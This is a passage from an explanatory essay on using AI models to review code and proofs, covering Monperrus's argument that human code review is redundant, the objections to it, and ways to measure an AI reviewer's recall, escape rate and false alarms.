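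Toda also thinks a competent person using a model like ChatGPT Pro would probably do better than a typical referee. Toda doesn't consider that a high standard, since none of the ten reviewers and advisers who evaluated the 2019 paper for various journals seemed to have read the faulty proof.

### The argument that human code review is redundant

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, thinks AI agents are already good enough to take over. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that software teams no longer need human code review to ensure quality. The fullest version of the argument, in a draft on Monperrus's website, makes three claims:

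1. AI agents can achieve every goal of code review faster and at lower cost than people. The goals include finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes.
2. Having AI write the code while people must review all of it is a dead end. People approve changes without real scrutiny, and they can't keep up with the volume.
3. For most routine changes, human review now costs more than it is worth. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on it, while fewer and fewer defects are ones that only a person would catch.

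The paper's conclusion is milder than its title. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible.

The second claim has the most support. Monperrus backs the point about careless approval with a 2015 paper that predates coding agents, but the company study by He and colleagues has since found that silent approvals increased as AI-written changes accumulated. But companies could also improve poor human review instead of abandoning it, for instance by asking reviewers to look for security problems.

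The first claim is weaker. Much of its evidence comes from SWE-bench, which tests whether AI systems can repair reported bugs, whereas a reviewer has to find unreported ones. Monperrus lists a proper comparison of agents' and people's detection rates as future research, and admits that without one, claims about which is better rest on "proxy evidence". The third claim depends on the same missing comparison, because nobody can judge the value of human review without knowing which defects only people catch.

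In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the best agent missed about 20% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. The agents were better than people at finding severe bugs but worse at finding code that would be hard to maintain. Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports review without people only for narrow, low-stakes changes.

Monperrus responds to the worry about missed defects by proposing that several independent agents must agree before a change goes through. Litvak's results suggest that this would help, but also that different models miss some of the same kinds of defects.

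Other objections concern purposes of review besides finding defects. The programmer who blogs as ezyang (2025) points out that if he only wanted a fault fixed, he could send his comments straight to Claude Code. He reviews a colleague's AI-written code partly to agree with that colleague on what good code looks like. Monperrus answers that agents can explain code on request, but accepts that teams would lose informal conversations and would need to replace them with things like mentoring and pair programming. *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, a reply to Monperrus, agrees that agents can take over the line-by-line search for defects but disputes that this makes review unnecessary.

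Replacing human reviewers with AI also raises the question of who is responsible for mistakes. Monperrus compares AI reviewers to the automatic tests that already block faulty releases without a named person behind each verdict. Monperrus also describes agents' reviews as deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same result, but Yang and colleagues report that agents' behaviour varies, so a second run may give a different verdict on the same code.

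### Measuring the checker

People who rely on an AI reviewer need to know how good it is. If a sound proof checker accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, but an AI reviewer's approval is only evidence that the work is correct. The strength of that evidence depends on the share of errors the reviewer catches.

Suppose 10% of changes are faulty and an AI reviewer examines every change, so the project's records show 100% coverage. By the earlier formula, 3.0% of accepted changes would be faulty if the reviewer caught 71.9% of faults, and 9.3% if it caught 8.1%, as Gemini Code Assist did in its test.

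Monperrus proposes three measures for teams that use AI reviewers. Recall is the share of planted or independently confirmed defects that the reviewer finds. The fix rate is the share of the reviewer's findings that are repaired without human action, so it doesn't show what the reviewer missed. The escape rate is the share of defects that reach users despite the reviewer's approval. Like the revert rate at the company, it counts only the defects that somebody notices. Recall is more reliable, but it applies only to faults like those in the test. Litvak does not know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers, and the benchmarks built from past bugs leave out bugs that nobody has found.

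False alarms need measuring too. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, about 51 per paper, and nobody established how many of them were right. Someone who has to read 51 comments on every paper will probably start skimming them.

Somebody also has to check the measurements. Litvak, Pereira and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all used AI models to decide whether a reviewer's comment matched the known error. Yang and colleagues compared 40 of these decisions with their own and found almost perfect agreement. Pereira and colleagues' AI judge agreed with the majority of three human experts on 71.7% of 60 comments, but the experts also often disagreed with each other. Litvak spot-checked the results instead of going through all 100 planted errors by hand, and remarked that "verification continues to be the bottleneck".

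Even so, an AI reviewer is much easier to measure than a human one. A team can test an AI on a thousand old changes with known bugs, which would be too much to ask of its staff, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. Repeating it is worthwhile because some newer models tested by Yang and colleagues found more bugs overall but missed some that an older model had caught.

People can then spot-check the changes the AI approves. Suppose 3% of those changes are still faulty and people check 100 at random. In the 2022 experiment, reviewers who were asked to look for security problems caught 54% of faults. At that rate, the checks have about an 80% chance of finding at least one fault. At the 12% that uninstructed reviewers caught, the chance is about 30%. Both estimates assume that the faults the AI missed are no harder than average for people to see, which nobody has yet tested.
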